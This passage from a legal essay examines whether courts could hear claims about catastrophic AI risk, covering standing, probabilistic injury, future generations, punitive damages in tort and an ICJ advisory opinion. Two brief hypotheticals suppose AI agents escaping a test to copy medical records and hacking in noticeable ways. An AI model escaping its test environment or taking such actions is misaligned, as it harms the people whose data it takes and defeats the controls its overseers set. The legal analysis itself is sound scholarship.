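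Britain might be a better defendant because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The European Court of Human Rights' *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2025) opens with a 2008 ruling against Britain. The judges held that a state claiming a "pioneer role" in new technology "bears special responsibility" for balancing its benefits against people's rights. But British law lets only victims rely on the Convention in court, so a foundation would lose the advantage that Dutch law gives it. People in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, cannot apply to the European Court, and the country has not accepted the UN Human Rights Committee's procedure for individual complaints either.

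The remedy would be difficult too, because governments have not endorsed any target for AI like the range behind the 25% order in *Urgenda*. A court could order the government to adopt a regulatory framework by a certain date, much as the Korean judges did with the missing climate targets. The government might then pass a weak law, and the foundation would have no agreed measure to show that the law was too weak.

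### One catastrophe or many separate accidents

Some American courts have let an organisation sue because at least one member was almost certain to suffer, although nobody could say which. Bradley and Young (2024), in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, describe a Florida case about voter registration. A civil rights organisation probably had 200 members whom a new law would affect, and the law allegedly caused officials to reject 2% of applicants from minorities. If each application is independent of the others, the chance that officials would reject at least one member is

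1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

Now suppose that each of the 18 million people in the Netherlands has a 1% chance of dying because of AI.

- If the deaths come from many separate accidents, about 180,000 people will die. Some victims are practically certain, including about 50 of the foundation's 5,000 supporters.
- If the deaths can come only from one catastrophe that kills everybody, there is a 1% chance that all 18 million people die and a 99% chance that nobody does.

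Each person's risk is 1% in both situations, and the expected number of deaths is 180,000, so an individual claimant's case is equally strong in both. If the accidents are separate, however, the foundation can argue that some of its supporters will almost certainly die. It cannot argue this about a single catastrophe, and recruiting more supporters would not help, for the same reason that Luciano Lliuya's neighbours could not have strengthened his case about the flood.

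A probability also means little without a period. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, over thirty years it comes to

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The German court found a 1% risk over thirty years too low in Luciano Lliuya's case, and might have decided differently if the risk had been 26%. Many well-known estimates of AI risk do not specify a time period.

For most harms, it is sensible to wait for better evidence because the victims can sue afterwards, but nobody could sue after an extinction. The German constitutional court relied on a milder version of this point in *Neubauer*. But the argument does not establish how likely the catastrophe has to be, and people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth could have made it too.

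### Counting a small chance as a present loss

Like Sand, Nash (2013), in *Standing's Expected Value*, would have American courts measure a risk by its expected value. He would count any expected loss as an injury, however small. An investment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $1 million has an expected value of $100, so a government that makes it worthless has caused a $100 loss. Nash puts the expected cost of a 1 in 100,000 risk of death at $60, using the government's own figures at the time. That implies a value of $6 million per life. A 1% risk of death from AI would then be a loss of

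0.01 × $6,000,000 = $60,000

for each person, and even a one-in-a-million risk would be a loss of $6.

Nash argues that judges can make such estimates because they already judge risks when they decide on bail or a temporary injunction. For standing, he says, they need only decide whether the expected loss is above zero. He admits that courts usually refuse to hear a nuisance claim before the nuisance exists, and that many AI claimants would be asking them to hear one that early.

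Nash's test would give nearly everyone standing over AI. He recognises that widely shared harm remains an obstacle to standing, but thinks that the Constitution does not require this obstacle and that Congress could remove it. A greater difficulty is that the test would give standing to both sides. A cancer patient could claim an expected loss from any rule that delays an AI-designed drug. If everybody qualifies, the test no longer helps judges to choose between claimants, and they must decide the whole dispute about the benefits and risks of AI on the merits.

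Bradley and Young reject any fixed probability threshold. They point out that the probability depends on how a judge describes the injury, as in the ozone case. A claimant may be unlikely to die in a catastrophe, for example, but she has already been exposed to the danger. They would let the law the claimant sues under determine which injuries count, and deal with most doubts about unlikely harms through the rules on timing and remedies. This would probably get a claim about AI catastrophe a more serious hearing, but the claimant would still have to persuade the judge that a small or unknown probability justifies an order.

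The Supreme Court is unlikely to go as far as Nash. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 faced only a risk that it would do so, and the Court held that such a risk alone is not enough to sue for damages. The Court was more open to claims for an order to prevent future harm, so people who fear an AI catastrophe would have a better chance seeking such an order than seeking damages.

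### Standing for people not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Martinez and Winter (2022), in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, report on their survey of more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. The respondents thought the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as it does now. The Environmental Law Institute gives the shares who saw a reasonable basis in existing law for granting standing to various groups:

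| Group | Share who saw a reasonable basis |
|---|---|
| People inside the country | 99% |
| People outside the country | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

These figures are surprisingly high, given that the German constitutional court and the Strasbourg Court have both held that people not yet born have no rights of their own, and few courts have let them sue. But the question set a low bar, because a lawyer can think an argument has a reasonable basis and still expect it to lose.

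Even if courts accepted claims on behalf of future people, such claims would fit an extinction case less well than a climate case. Someone born in 2060 will have to live with the warming that today's emissions cause. If AI kills everyone in 2040, nobody will be born in 2060, so a lawyer would be representing people who will exist only if the catastrophe does not happen. It would be much simpler to sue on behalf of living people, who could be killed.

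Only 56% of the respondents thought there were workable legal ways to influence the long-term future with regard to AI, compared with 84% for climate change. The AI figure was the lowest for any of the seven risks in the results. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

### Claims that courts would hear more easily

A claimant could start with a smaller harm that has already occurred. Suppose AI agents escape from a test and copy a patient's medical records. She could complain under Article 8 that the state failed to protect her private life by letting companies run such tests on computers connected to the internet. Nobody would doubt that she was a victim. If she won, the state might have to require companies to isolate their tests, which would also reduce the risk of a worse escape. But a judge would have little reason to also restrict how capable the systems may become,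 since that would do little to protect her records.

An association could instead demand that the government assess the danger and publish what it finds. *Greenpeace Nordic* is the best precedent, because the right to information in that case did not depend on whether any harm followed. Courts can enforce such a duty without deciding what level of AI is safe. The association would still need the Strasbourg court to extend its rule on standing beyond climate cases. Even then, the government could assess the risk carefully and still permit everything. The companies hold most of the relevant information, so the assessment would be of little use unless the law made them hand it over.

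### Making smaller accidents pay for the catastrophe

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) thinks ordinary liability law can do more than most people expect. Its main limitation is that some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and after an extinction nobody could collect. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

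In a simplified example, releasing an AI system creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. It also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident costing $5 million. The expected cost of the catastrophe is

$10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million.

No court could collect that money after the catastrophe, so it has to come from the smaller accident. Since that accident has only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be

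$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.

The proposal avoids the problem of standing because the claimant has already been injured by the smaller accident. It also gives developers a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. According to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026), the plan also includes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

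One difficulty is that the punitive damages in the example are 2,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that a ratio of ten or more will rarely be constitutional. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which courts find so hard in the other cases. Here the estimate would determine the size of the award rather than whether the claimant gets a hearing.

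Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, for example by stopping AI agents from hacking in ways that people notice. The answer proposed in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is to make damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A company would pay more if the steps that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges in a post that this method does not work when no smaller accidents precede the catastrophe. It also points out that it is hard to hold a developer liable when its progress pushes rivals into taking more risks.

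### An advisory opinion on AI

No government appears to have proposed asking the International Court of Justice what states must do about catastrophic AI risk. Such a request would suit the subject because it doesn't require a victim. The court's climate opinion also shows how an answer can gain political weight. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the UN General Assembly, in a May 2026 resolution, welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law".

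The judges would have less law and science to rely on than in 2025. They could apply a state's customary duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, along with human rights law, but the climate opinion also rested on three decades of treaties and on scientific findings that nobody seriously disputed. If the judges answered that the law on AI was still too undeveloped, reluctant governments could quote them for years. A narrow question would be safer, such as whether a state must assess a highly dangerous AI project and warn other countries before allowing it.

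### Whether to go to court at all

Some lawyers would leave AI mainly to legislation. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) expects Convention cases on AI only after countries have applied their own AI rules, and thinks states should take the lead. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the UN Human Rights Committee's 2019 guidance on the right to life, worries in a white paper about overloading human rights norms that governments wrote for other purposes. Weil reports that his critics see liability law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place.

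Claimants also have reason to hesitate because a defeat can hurt later cases. The neighbours of Beznau II lost under the strict test from the earlier Mühleberg case, and the challenge to President Trump's energy orders failed partly because *Juliana* had been dismissed. A foundation that sued over AI too early, with thin evidence and a very broad demand, could set a similar precedent against a later claimant with a stronger case.

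Legislation can fail too. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024, and critics argue that such laws sacrifice sure benefits to prevent speculative harm. But a legislature can deal with several problems that courts cannot. It can act on a 1% risk without identifying a victim, set a testing standard that a judge could later enforce, and require companies to disclose what they know.

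A legislature can also decide who may enforce the law. A Dutch statute could let any qualified organisation sue a developer that skips a required safety test, and the organisation would have to prove only that the test did not take place. This would be harder in American federal courts, because Congress cannot remove the requirement of a concrete injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the conservation groups in *Lujan* lost because they had not shown such an injury.
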